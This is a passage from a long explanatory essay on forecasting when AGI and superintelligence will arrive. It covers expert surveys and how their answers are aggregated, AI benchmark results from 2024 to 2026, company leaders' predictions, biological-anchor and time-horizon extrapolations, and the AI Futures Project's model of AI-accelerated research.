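All these calculations combine the medians as if one person held both beliefs, but the median answers may not have come from the same person. Suppose one person gives HLMI by 2040 a 90% chance and superintelligence within thirty years of it a 20% chance, a second person gives them 50% and 75%, and a third gives them 10% and 90%. The medians are 50% and 75%, as in the survey, and multiplying them gives a 37.5% chance of both. But the three people's own chances of both are 18%, 37.5% and 9%, so the median is 18%,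 less than half that figure.

In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni avoided this problem by directly asking 193 fellows of a leading AI society when superintelligence, as Bostrom defined it, would arrive. Eighty replied. None chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. The options were too broad to give a median year, but most of these senior researchers thought superintelligence was unlikely before 2041.

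### Turning thousands of answers into one curve

No respondent in the AI Impacts surveys drew a full curve. Each gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance in 5 years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. Then they averaged the curves. If Fᵢ(t) is the chance that person i gives to HLMI by year t, the combined chance is

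P(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

and the published 50% year is the year in which P(t) reaches one half.

This works well when people roughly agree. When they don't, the 50% year can be very unstable. If one researcher is certain that full automation will come by 2035 and another is certain that it won't come before 2150, their average probability is 50% for the whole period in between. Adding a third researcher who agrees with the first would move the 50% year to 2035 or earlier, and adding one who agrees with the second would move it to 2150 or later.

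Adamczewski found that researchers' probabilities for full automation of labour (FAOL) by 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. This may be part of the reason the FAOL year jumped from 2138 to 2164 and then to 2116 between surveys, and it helps explain why the average curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843. A 48-year shift in the FAOL year therefore doesn't mean that a typical researcher's date moved by 48 years.

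Adamczewski also criticised the gamma curves. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three of a person's points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. More than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. But replacing the gamma curves with ones that pass through every point barely changed the combined result. Adamczewski suggests this may be because most of the original fits were acceptable, but doesn't fully understand it.

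Replacing the mean with the median mattered more. The median gives lower chances in the early years and higher ones later, because a few people with very early dates pull the mean up at first and a few with very late dates hold it down afterwards. The published date of 2027 for a ten per cent chance of HLMI therefore partly reflects a minority who thought it was very close. Adamczewski preferred the median because it gives the same result whether you combine probabilities or years, but had very low confidence that it was an improvement.

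The largest change was to treat the questions about tasks and occupations as two versions of one question and give them equal weight. With all the changes, Adamczewski got a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The published HLMI curve reaches 20% in 2031, seventeen years earlier.

Adamczewski argued that publishing two separate results lets readers pick the one they like. Of seven academic articles that cited either date from the 2023 survey, six gave only the year for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and none gave only the year for full automation of labor (FAOL).

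AI Impacts published the criticism on its own website and plans to use Adamczewski's code for future surveys. However, the October 2025 paper by Grace and colleagues still uses gamma curves and the mean, and still reports tasks and occupations separately. One argument for reporting them separately is that a combined median of 2073 is a compromise between two sets of answers that are decades apart, and few people may hold that view.

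### How wording moves the date

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts is hard to defend. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every, or nearly every, occupation too. Yet the forecast date for FAOL was 69 years later than the one for HLMI in the 2023 survey, and more than sixty years later in the two earlier surveys. Respondents were randomly assigned one question or the other, so the gap must come from the questions rather than from differences between the respondents.

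Besides the missing instruction to assume no major disruption, Grace and colleagues mention one other possible cause, the questions that came just before. Before answering the FAOL question, people had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, then name an occupation that would be among the last to go and estimate a date for that too. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for automating all of them. The HLMI question had no such exercise before it, and someone reading quickly could easily take "every task" to mean "most of the things people do".

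The forecasts also depended on how each question was asked. Half the respondents named the years by which they thought the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance for set dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Both methods should describe the same curve, but asking about set dates produced later forecasts in all three surveys. In 2023, respondents who named years gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2040, 17 years ahead, while those who gave chances for set dates put it at 2057, 34 years ahead.

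The unprocessed answers that Adamczewski published make both effects easy to see.

| 2023 question | Median answers when people named the years | Median answers when people were given the years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% by 2028, 50% by 2043, 90% by 2073 | 10% by 2033, 30% by 2043, 50% by 2063 |
| FAOL | 10% by 2063, 50% by 2093, 90% by 2123 | 0% by 2033, 2% by 2043, 10% by 2073 |

Researchers from the same pool, in the same month, gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance by 2043 and full automation of labor (FAOL) only a 10% chance by 2073. Perhaps people asked for the year when the chance reaches 90% feel pushed to name one within a lifetime or two, while people asked for the chance within 10 years find it natural to give a small number. Nobody has shown which question format better captures what researchers believe, and many may have no settled belief.

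In both Müller and Bostrom's survey and the 2026 security survey, respondents named the years themselves, which gives earlier dates. Their results are therefore best compared with the 2023 survey's figure of 2040, not its combined figure of 2047.

Superforecasters were inconsistent too. After the XPT ended, the organisers sent a follow-up questionnaire without prizes or teamwork. About 38% of the superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise by the end of 2072, but only about 26% gave it at least a 50% chance of arising by 2070.

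The AI specialists did worse on a question about the economy. Their median forecasts were a 15% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and a 5% chance that it would before 2100. The years before 2100 include those before 2070, so the second figure can't be lower if everyone is consistent. Hadshar calls the forecasters' views inconsistent, which seems fair. Wording alone can easily produce differences of ten or twenty years between surveys.

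### Who answers

People with short timelines have more reason to attend AGI conferences and to answer surveys about AGI. The four groups surveyed in 2012/13 show how much this can matter, as does a more recent poll. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in the field of existential risk gave a median of 2033 for AI able to automate over 90% of all jobs, including physical ones. Two months later, the LEAP experts gave 2050 for a milestone that excludes physical work, even assuming it arrives this century.

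Müller and Bostrom chose their groups partly for their different leanings. The philosophers were often critical of big claims for AI, while the AGI researchers were committed to pursuing it. Müller and Bostrom also avoided phrases such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" so that the questionnaire would not be linked to one camp. But their invitation named both of them and mentioned Bostrom's upcoming book on superintelligence, and the two groups that already knew them replied at much higher rates.

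The 2023 AI Impacts survey had a response rate of 15%, so it could have a similar problem on a larger scale. Grace and colleagues reply that the invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so people knew little about the survey's content when deciding whether to take part. They also looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were less likely than average to respond. Neither seniority nor number of citations made a significant difference to the HLMI dates.

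That is fairly reassuring, but it can't rule out bias, because two people with the same job and citation count may still disagree about AI. Opinions differed most clearly by where respondents had studied. Those with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI eleven years earlier than the rest.

Grace and colleagues point out that only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI might arrive, so committed enthusiasts and worriers can't have dominated the survey. This answers the charge of bias well, but it also means most of the 2,778 researchers gave quick opinions on something they had not studied closely.

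The security survey is more open to bias. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited respondents through their own professional networks and referrals from earlier participants, and paid them $150 each. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely, supported the project. More than 93% of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy.

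The surveyors accept that their sample probably has too many people who see AI as an important issue, and they don't claim that it represents the whole profession. Their estimates of 2032 and 2038 are good evidence that some experienced officials now expect superintelligence within about twelve years, but weak evidence that AI researchers do, because no published survey has repeated the AI Impacts questions since October 2023.

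## Would 2024 also have been too early?

2024 would also have been too early, though by a much smaller margin than 1997. The best AI systems of 2024 were trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and they did well in hard exams. But they failed more often than not at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour, and they solved almost none of the research-level maths problems that Epoch AI set them. They were far from outperforming the best humans in practically every field, as a superintelligence would. Still, 2024 is less far-fetched than 1997, because computers were already fast enough to match the brain by most estimates, and some older forecasters had thought human-level AI was possible by then.

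### Minutes of work

In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, a single model that handled text, images and speech. Its rival Anthropic followed in June with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which became popular with programmers. In September OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, which worked through a problem at length in writing before answering.

METR measured these models mostly in hindsight, since it introduced the time horizon in March 2025. By then the best models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% time horizon of around 50 minutes, according to Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025). *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page that reproduces METR's first results, lists shorter time horizons for the 2024 models, with 9.2 minutes for GPT-4o, 18.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 22 for o1-preview. METR put the finished o1, released that December, at about 40 minutes.

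These figures are rough. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) tested GPT-4o on the same tasks with different software and got 6 minutes instead of 9.2. With a new set of tasks as well, the result was 5 minutes. The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculated that a systematic error in them as large as the usual difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put o1-preview anywhere from 10 to 50 minutes. The gaps between the 2024 models may also mean little, because Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI systems.

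The change since then is much too big to be an error of this kind. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, it is about 110 times o1-preview's horizon of 22 minutes. The week is uncertain because METR estimated most of the human times for its newest tasks. But even if the week is 2.3 times too long and the 22 minutes 2.3 times too short, the horizon has grown about twentyfold in two years.

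Horizons on everyday work are much shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. Naam estimated that the horizon on real research tasks, at an 80% success rate, was roughly 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart, for the same models and success rate, were 33 and 41 times as long. Some of the tasks may have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. There are no such figures for 2024, but horizons were presumably even shorter then.

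### Exams and unfamiliar problems

The models of 2024 looked strongest on questions like those in textbooks. They correctly answered 98% of the maths questions in MMLU, a widely used test, according to Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills*. OpenAI reported that o1 got about 78% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions on which people with doctorates in the subject got about 70%. Scores in competition maths varied more. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%.

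In November 2024, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced a much harder test, made up of hundreds of original problems written by expert mathematicians. A specialist typically needs hours or days to solve one. Because most of the problems were unpublished, the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each solved under 2%, even though they could write and run programs to check their work (*New secret math benchmark stumps AI models and PhDs alike*).

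That result was out of date within six weeks. On 20 December OpenAI announced o3, which it said had solved about 25% of the problems. The version it released the following April solved only about 10% when Epoch AI tested it. Epoch AI found that by late 2025 models had together solved 57% of the problems at least once, and thought about 20% were probably out of reach for those models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 98% on Tier 4, a harder set that Epoch AI added in 2025.

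| Test | Models released in 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 9 minutes (GPT-4o) to about 40 (o1) | about a working week (GPT-6 Astra) |
| FrontierMath | under 2% | 98% on the harder Tier 4 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI, puzzles with unfamiliar rules | 5% (GPT-4o), 18% (o1-preview) | 99.9% on the third version (GPT-6 Astra) |
| OSWorld, operating a computer | 15% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 73% on OSWorld 2.0 (GPT-6 Astra) |
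| Remote Labor Index, freelance projects | no score; best agent 2.5% in October 2025 | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

Except for the Remote Labor Index, the two columns come from different versions of a test, because the models kept outgrowing the old ones.

### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index is probably the most relevant of these tests to superintelligence, because it covers many kinds of work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025. They gave AI agents real projects that freelancers had been paid for, such as product designs, animations and data analysis, and counted how often people judged the result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. All the agents in that first round were newer than GPT-4o and o1, so the models of 2024 would probably have scored close to zero.

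Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, against about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. That is a very large rise in thirteen months, but the best model tested still falls short of an ordinary paid professional on more than half the projects. Superintelligence would have to do much better than the best professionals on nearly all of them.

Other new tests support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scored 12% on a test of difficult work in fields such as chip design, law and biology. METR's staff have seen some progress in how well models design evaluations. According to Newsroom America, the results were "clearly below the bar" in late 2025,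 while Anthropic's Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar".

The models of 2024 were far behind later models that are still not superintelligent. The best argument that 2024 was not too early comes from specialised systems. That July, two Google DeepMind programs solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and finished one point short of a gold medal, although one problem took them three days. AI could already match some of the world's best young mathematicians at one kind of task, but neither program could handle everyday tasks such as writing a decent email.

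### Was something better hidden?

Companies hold back models that are better than the ones they sell. For example, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before releasing it. So it is reasonable to ask whether a company had AGI, or something more capable, without disclosing it.

The best-known claim that AGI had already been achieved was a joke. In September 2023, an anonymous Twitter account posted that OpenAI had achieved AGI internally. About a week later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the same thing on Reddit, then edited the comment to say he was "just memeing" and would not announce AGI that way. People still quote his first sentence without the correction. The phrase caught on, and by October Thompson (2023) had used it as the title of a reworked short story, *AGI achieved internally*, about a company that secretly builds a superintelligence.

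The reports about Q*, pronounced "Q-star", had more substance. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and agreed within days to take him back. Reuters then reported that before the dismissal, several researchers had written to the board about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity, and that some staff saw a project called Q* as a possible breakthrough towards AGI. Reuters had not seen the letter, and The Verge quoted a source who said the board never received one. Even in the Reuters account, Q* could only solve maths problems at the level of a primary-school pupil, and the excitement was about what the method might lead to.

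Reuters reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had renamed the Q* project Strawberry, and two months later the company released the result as o1-preview. The staff who thought Q* was important were right, since nearly all leading models now reason at length before answering. But even after ten more months of work, o1-preview had a time horizon of about 22 minutes and solved under 2% of FrontierMath. The version that alarmed people in 2023 was presumably weaker.

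Other claims depended on a generous definition. In February 2024 Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and later started a competitor, sued the company and argued that GPT-4 was already AGI. This mattered because Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology did not cover AGI, which also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to announce AGI rather than hide it. In December 2024 Vahid Kazemi, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the company had already achieved AGI with o1. He meant a system "better than most humans at most tasks", and explicitly ruled out superintelligence by adding that it was not better than every human at every task. Even the weaker claim is hard to reconcile with the 2.5% that newer agents scored on freelance work the following year.

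Later releases also limit how good a hidden model could have been. A secret model a full year ahead in November 2024 would have been about as good as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. METR measured that model's time horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes. A two-year lead, far longer than GPT-4's seven months, would have produced something like Claude Fable 5.2, which isn't superintelligent either.

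This reasoning would miss a project that used a completely different approach and never contributed to any product. OpenAI seems not to have had such a project. In an interview in August 2026, almost three years after the joke, Altman said the company was "not quite yet" at AGI but that by the end of the year it would have an internal system he would call AGI.

### What company leaders predicted

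The heads of AI companies made some of the boldest forecasts of 2023 and 2024, and even they put AGI and superintelligence at least a year or so away.

| Who | When | What they expected | Date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May 2023 | superintelligence, possibly within ten years | by 2033 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | August 2023 | "human-level" AI, possibly in two to three years | 2025–2026 |
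| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind | late 2023 | AGI, with a 50% chance | by 2028 |
| Sam Altman | around the end of 2023 | AGI, possibly in four or five years | 2027–2029 |
| Elon Musk | April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human, probably the next year and within two | 2025–2026 |
| Robin Li, head of Baidu | May 2024 | AGI, more than ten years away | after 2034 |
| Sam Altman | September 2024 | superintelligence, possibly in "a few thousand days" | about 2030–2033 |
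| Dario Amodei | October 2024 | "powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields | 2026 at the earliest |

People sometimes say Altman predicted AGI for 2025 as well. In November 2024 an interviewer asked what he was excited about for the coming year, and he answered "AGI" before mentioning that he was expecting a child. It is hard to tell whether he meant it as a forecast.

Musk's two-year prediction from April 2024 has failed, since no AI in April 2026 was smarter than the smartest human in any general sense. Whether Amodei's first prediction came true depends on what "human-level" means. He was describing a model that would seem like a well-educated person in a conversation of an hour or so, and that was a fair description of AI by August 2026. But AI was not human-level at doing whole jobs.

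Amodei's second prediction is harder to judge. He gave 2026 as the earliest date and said it could take much longer, so he won't have been wrong if the year ends without powerful AI. In January 2025 he went further, saying that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything was most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. That no longer looks rash in mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* project, high-school maths was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, and two years later OpenAI reported that its model had helped solve long-standing open problems. AI still has a long way to go in freelance work.

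All these people except Li led or had founded companies that were raising money on the promise of AGI, which is a reason to discount their dates. They had also seen models that the public hadn't.

### What earlier forecasters had allowed

Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and 2024 is well inside that window. Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach his upper estimate of the brain's computing power by 2024 at the latest, and they reached it sooner. The median respondent to the 2012/13 survey gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022, so a forecaster who agreed would have been only mildly surprised to see it in 2024.

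The same respondents gave a median 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of human-level AI. Multiplying this by their median 10% chance of human-level AI by 2022 gives a 1% chance that both would happen. Counting the other ways superintelligence could have arrived by 2024 raises the total to perhaps 2%. This is below the 10% threshold, so by their estimates 2024 was too early.

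Forecasts made closer to 2024 made that date look even less likely. In 2022, AI researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2029, and the experts in that year's forecasting tournament gave the weaker milestone of "advanced AI" only a 5% chance by the same year. Good's forecast of 1994, give or take ten years, also included 1997, so old forecasts alone don't distinguish 1997 from 2024 very well.

The two years differ more clearly in their technology. The fastest computer of 1997 was too slow to match the brain even by Moravec's low estimate. In 2024 a single Nvidia H100, the standard chip for training AI, ran at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith had thought was more likely than not enough to match the brain. Meta used up to 16,000 of these chips to train Llama 3.1, its largest language model of that year. Together they were about 160 times faster than Bostrom's upper estimate for the brain.

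Far less was also missing from the methods in 2024 than in 1997. Developers already had a general method that improved with more computing, which developers in 1997 would have had to invent. OpenAI and Anthropic did not publish the training compute of GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for Llama 3.1, nearly twice the estimate for GPT-4. The largest data centre at the end of 2025 could have done about 33 times as many operations as Llama 3.1 took in three months. If better methods halve the compute needed every eight months, they would make up that difference in about five halvings, or a little over three years. To train GPT-4 in a year on the fastest computer of 1997, researchers would have needed methods from about 38 years later, including the 25 years of advances that went into GPT-4. Neither calculation gives a date for superintelligence, because nobody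 knows how much training it needs.

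## How do forecasters calculate a date from trends?

Forecasters choose a quantity that has been growing steadily, estimate how much of it a milestone would require, and calculate when the trend will reach that amount. The quantity might be the computing power a company can afford, the length of the tasks AI can finish, or how much AI speeds up the people building it. The growth rates come largely from data, but the required amount is mostly a guess, and a different guess can move the date by years or even decades.

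### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published the best-known calculation of this kind in a 2020 draft report on "biological anchors". To predict when transformative AI would arrive, she estimated how much compute it would take to train one with 2020 methods, and when somebody would be able to pay for that much compute.

Nobody knew the first number, so Cotra took six guesses from biology and gave each a weight.

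| Anchor | What training would take | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | as much computing as a brain does while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations | 5% |
| Short horizon | a brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | the same, with feedback within hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | the same, with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
| Genome | a network with about as many weights as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
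| Evolution | as much computing as all nervous systems have done since the first neurons, about 10⁴¹ operations | 10% |

She kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six were too low.

The lifetime figure uses a brain speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, which Carlsmith thought was more likely than not to be enough. A 32-year-old has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, so the total is 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations. The evolution figure is 10¹⁷ times larger.

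For the three horizon anchors, Cotra multiplied the network's computing per second by the length of each lesson and the number of lessons. A lesson lasts until there is feedback on whether the network's action worked. That feedback is immediate for a model predicting the next word, but it might take a year for one learning to run a company, so each of that model's lessons would require far more computing.

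To estimate when developers could afford enough computing, Cotra assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that this spending would double every two years, up to about 1% of a large country's annual output. She expected the price of computing to halve about every two and a half years, and better methods to halve the amount of computing needed every two to three years.

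Suppose the right requirement is 10³³ operations with 2020 methods, and a dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations in 2020. By the start of 2025, better methods have cut the requirement to 2.5 × 10³² operations, and $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶. The requirement is still 625,000 times larger, a gap of about 19 doublings. Rising spending, falling prices and better methods together close 1/2 + 1/2.5 + 1/2.5 = 1.3 doublings a year, so the gap closes in late 2039.

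Combining all the anchors, Cotra estimated a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a 50% chance by about 2050. In August 2022 she moved those dates to 2030 and 2040, because she had settled on a lower bar for transformative AI, closer to AI that could automate research, and thought it more plausible that training on short lessons would be enough.

Her assumption about methods turned out to matter most. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, which led her to expect methods to improve by about 30% a year. Ho and colleagues later estimated that the computing language models need to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Using that rate in the example, with nothing else changed, moves the date from late 2039 to late 2030.

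Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that brains and AI systems use computing so differently that one tells you little about the other, and that Moravec had already tried something similar and got dates that were too early. The width of Cotra's range is a partial answer, since she didn't claim to know which anchor was right. But with a range of seventeen orders of magnitude, the date depends mostly on how she weighted the anchors, and the weights are her own judgment. At least one anchor, the lifetime figure, now looks too low. GPT-4 did not transform the world, even though its training took about twenty times that figure and used better methods than those of 2020.

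### Extrapolating time horizons

With METR's time horizons, forecasters can avoid estimating how much computing a mind needs. The newsletter Understanding AI gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The horizon therefore rose tenfold in 21 months, doubling every 6.3 months, and then eighteenfold in 14 months, doubling every 3.4 months. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* gives similar doubling times, about 7 months historically and 3.5 since some point in 2024, and suggests that models that reason at length before answering may explain the change.

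To get a date, a forecaster needs a current horizon H₀, a horizon H that would be enough, and a doubling time d. The wait is

d × log₂(H / H₀)

Take H₀ as 40 hours at the end of 2026, which is roughly GPT-6 Astra's working week.

| Horizon assumed to be enough | Doublings needed | Date if d is 4 months | Date if d is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| a working month (167 hours) | 2.1 | September 2027 | March 2028 |
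| a working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | November 2028 | April 2030 |
| three working years (6,000 hours) | 7.2 | May 2029 | March 2031 |

The slower doubling time delays the date by six months if a month-long horizon is enough, and by almost two years if a three-year horizon is needed. These dates also assume a 50% success rate, and an employer would want a higher one. In METR's original data, the 80% horizon was about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon. If that still holds, requiring 80% adds 2.3 doublings and moves the date for a working-year horizon to August 2029 or August 2031, depending on the doubling time.

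Nobody has a good argument for any particular row. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, used to think full automation of coding would need an 80% horizon of three years. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, that change alone makes his forecast about six months earlier.

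Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) says AI is unlikely to reach a one-month time horizon at 80% reliability by the start of 2028. It adds that even if this happened, full automation of AI research would probably not follow in time. On the numbers above, the fast trend reaches that horizon in mid-2028.

The date also depends on the shape of the curve. The formula assumes that every doubling takes equally long, but someone who can manage a two-year project may need little extra skill for a four-year one. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The horizon then reaches a working year in June 2028 instead of November, and it becomes infinite by May 2030 because the doubling times add up to only 40 months.

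Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and checked how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures, including time horizons, showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models. Past data can't settle whether that acceleration will continue, because a one-off gain from a new technique and a curve that keeps steepening can look much the same for a year or two.

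The trend could also slow down. Time horizons have grown while training compute was growing exponentially, and that growth in compute can't continue forever. If horizons depend on compute, AI could become able to complete month-long tasks at 80% reliability as much as seven years later than the simple trend suggests, based on OpenAI's projections of its own computing power.

### The AI Futures Model

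Neither method above accounts for AI speeding up its own development. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, published at the end of December 2025, introduced a model built around that feedback.

The model's central quantity is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If methods become four times as efficient, a run of 10²⁷ operations counts as 4 × 10²⁷. Researchers raise efficiency by thinking of ideas, writing code to test them and running experiments, which also require computers. As effective compute grows, AI improves and does more of the researchers' work, so efficiency rises faster.

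The milestones follow the order in which AI takes over that work. The automated coder does all the programming. To become a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), AI must also have "research taste", the judgment to pick experiments worth running. Then come top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) and finally superintelligence, which the group defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, so progress through the later steps speeds up only if AI adds research labour faster than the problems get harder.

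The group first used METR's horizons to forecast when the automated coder would arrive. By August 2026 it saw "huge weaknesses" in this method and doubted whether any finite horizon corresponds to the milestone. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* therefore adds two measures. One is the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The other, which the group prefers, is coding uplift, or how many times faster programmers at AI companies work because of AI.

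The simplest version of the uplift method needs three numbers. Kokotajlo used a present uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for the automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. The doubling time applies to the uplift minus one, since an uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference. That difference has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026 gives May 2028 for the automated coder.

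This threshold is less arbitrary than a time horizon. The full model's median for it is 32 instead of 20, which would delay the date by only about three and a half months. The date depends more on the present uplift, which METR's study of developers estimated at between 1.04 and 1.2. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, and starting from 1.04 moves it to about the spring of 2030. METR thought these figures were too low. The most enthusiastic users of AI didn't want to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the developers withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI.

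The doubling time came from surveys of Anthropic's staff, who reported an uplift of 1.25 in September 2025 and 4 the following April. Taken literally, those figures imply a doubling every two months. AI Futures Project corrected for an unusually good model in the second survey and got about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to colleagues. People probably exaggerate how much AI helps them, but if they exaggerate by the same proportion each time, this makes the starting level wrong without affecting the doubling time.

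Kokotajlo was struck that horizons, uplift and revenue gave him nearly the same date for the automated coder. The agreement is some reassurance, but less than if three independent forecasters had agreed, because he chose the inputs for all three. The group admits that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, but says it mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing inputs.

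### How the group's dates moved

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. In the scenario, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder by March 2027, a superhuman AI researcher in August and superintelligence by the end of the year.

The writers thought 2027 was the most likely single year for superintelligence to arrive, but many readers thought they were predicting that it probably would arrive then. The most likely year can differ from the median. Someone might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still expect a later date. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028 by publication, and his co-authors' medians extended into the early 2030s.

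| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | probably 2027 | probably 2027 |

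Eli Lifland, the other long-standing forecaster in the table, leads the all-time rankings of RAND's forecasting platform.

The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, largely because it included a smaller AI speedup to research before that point. By April 2026 the forecast dates were moving earlier again. METR had revised its test, new AI models had kept to the faster trend, and Kokotajlo and Lifland had cut their estimated doubling times from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

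The August medians don't show how much the forecasters disagreed about the later years. Kokotajlo and Lifland both put the chance of an automated coder at 10% by 2027, but Kokotajlo's estimate reached 90% by April 2030 and Lifland's only by October 2070. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, had a median of January 2029 and a 90% date of 2050. The group said in August that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government ban or a voluntary pause would push the real dates back.

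### METR's estimate and the 1.7× figure

The group changed its mind because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. The report concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

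The measurement came from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the old pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

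Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, turned this into an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7×. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9. AI's share of that increase is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and adding it to the old rate of 1 gives 1.72. At that pace, a year brings about as much progress as twenty months used to. The update put Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, whereas in August the group had thought real-world progress was behind it.

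Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, the August model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate was too high. How much to change a forecast depends on which seems more likely.

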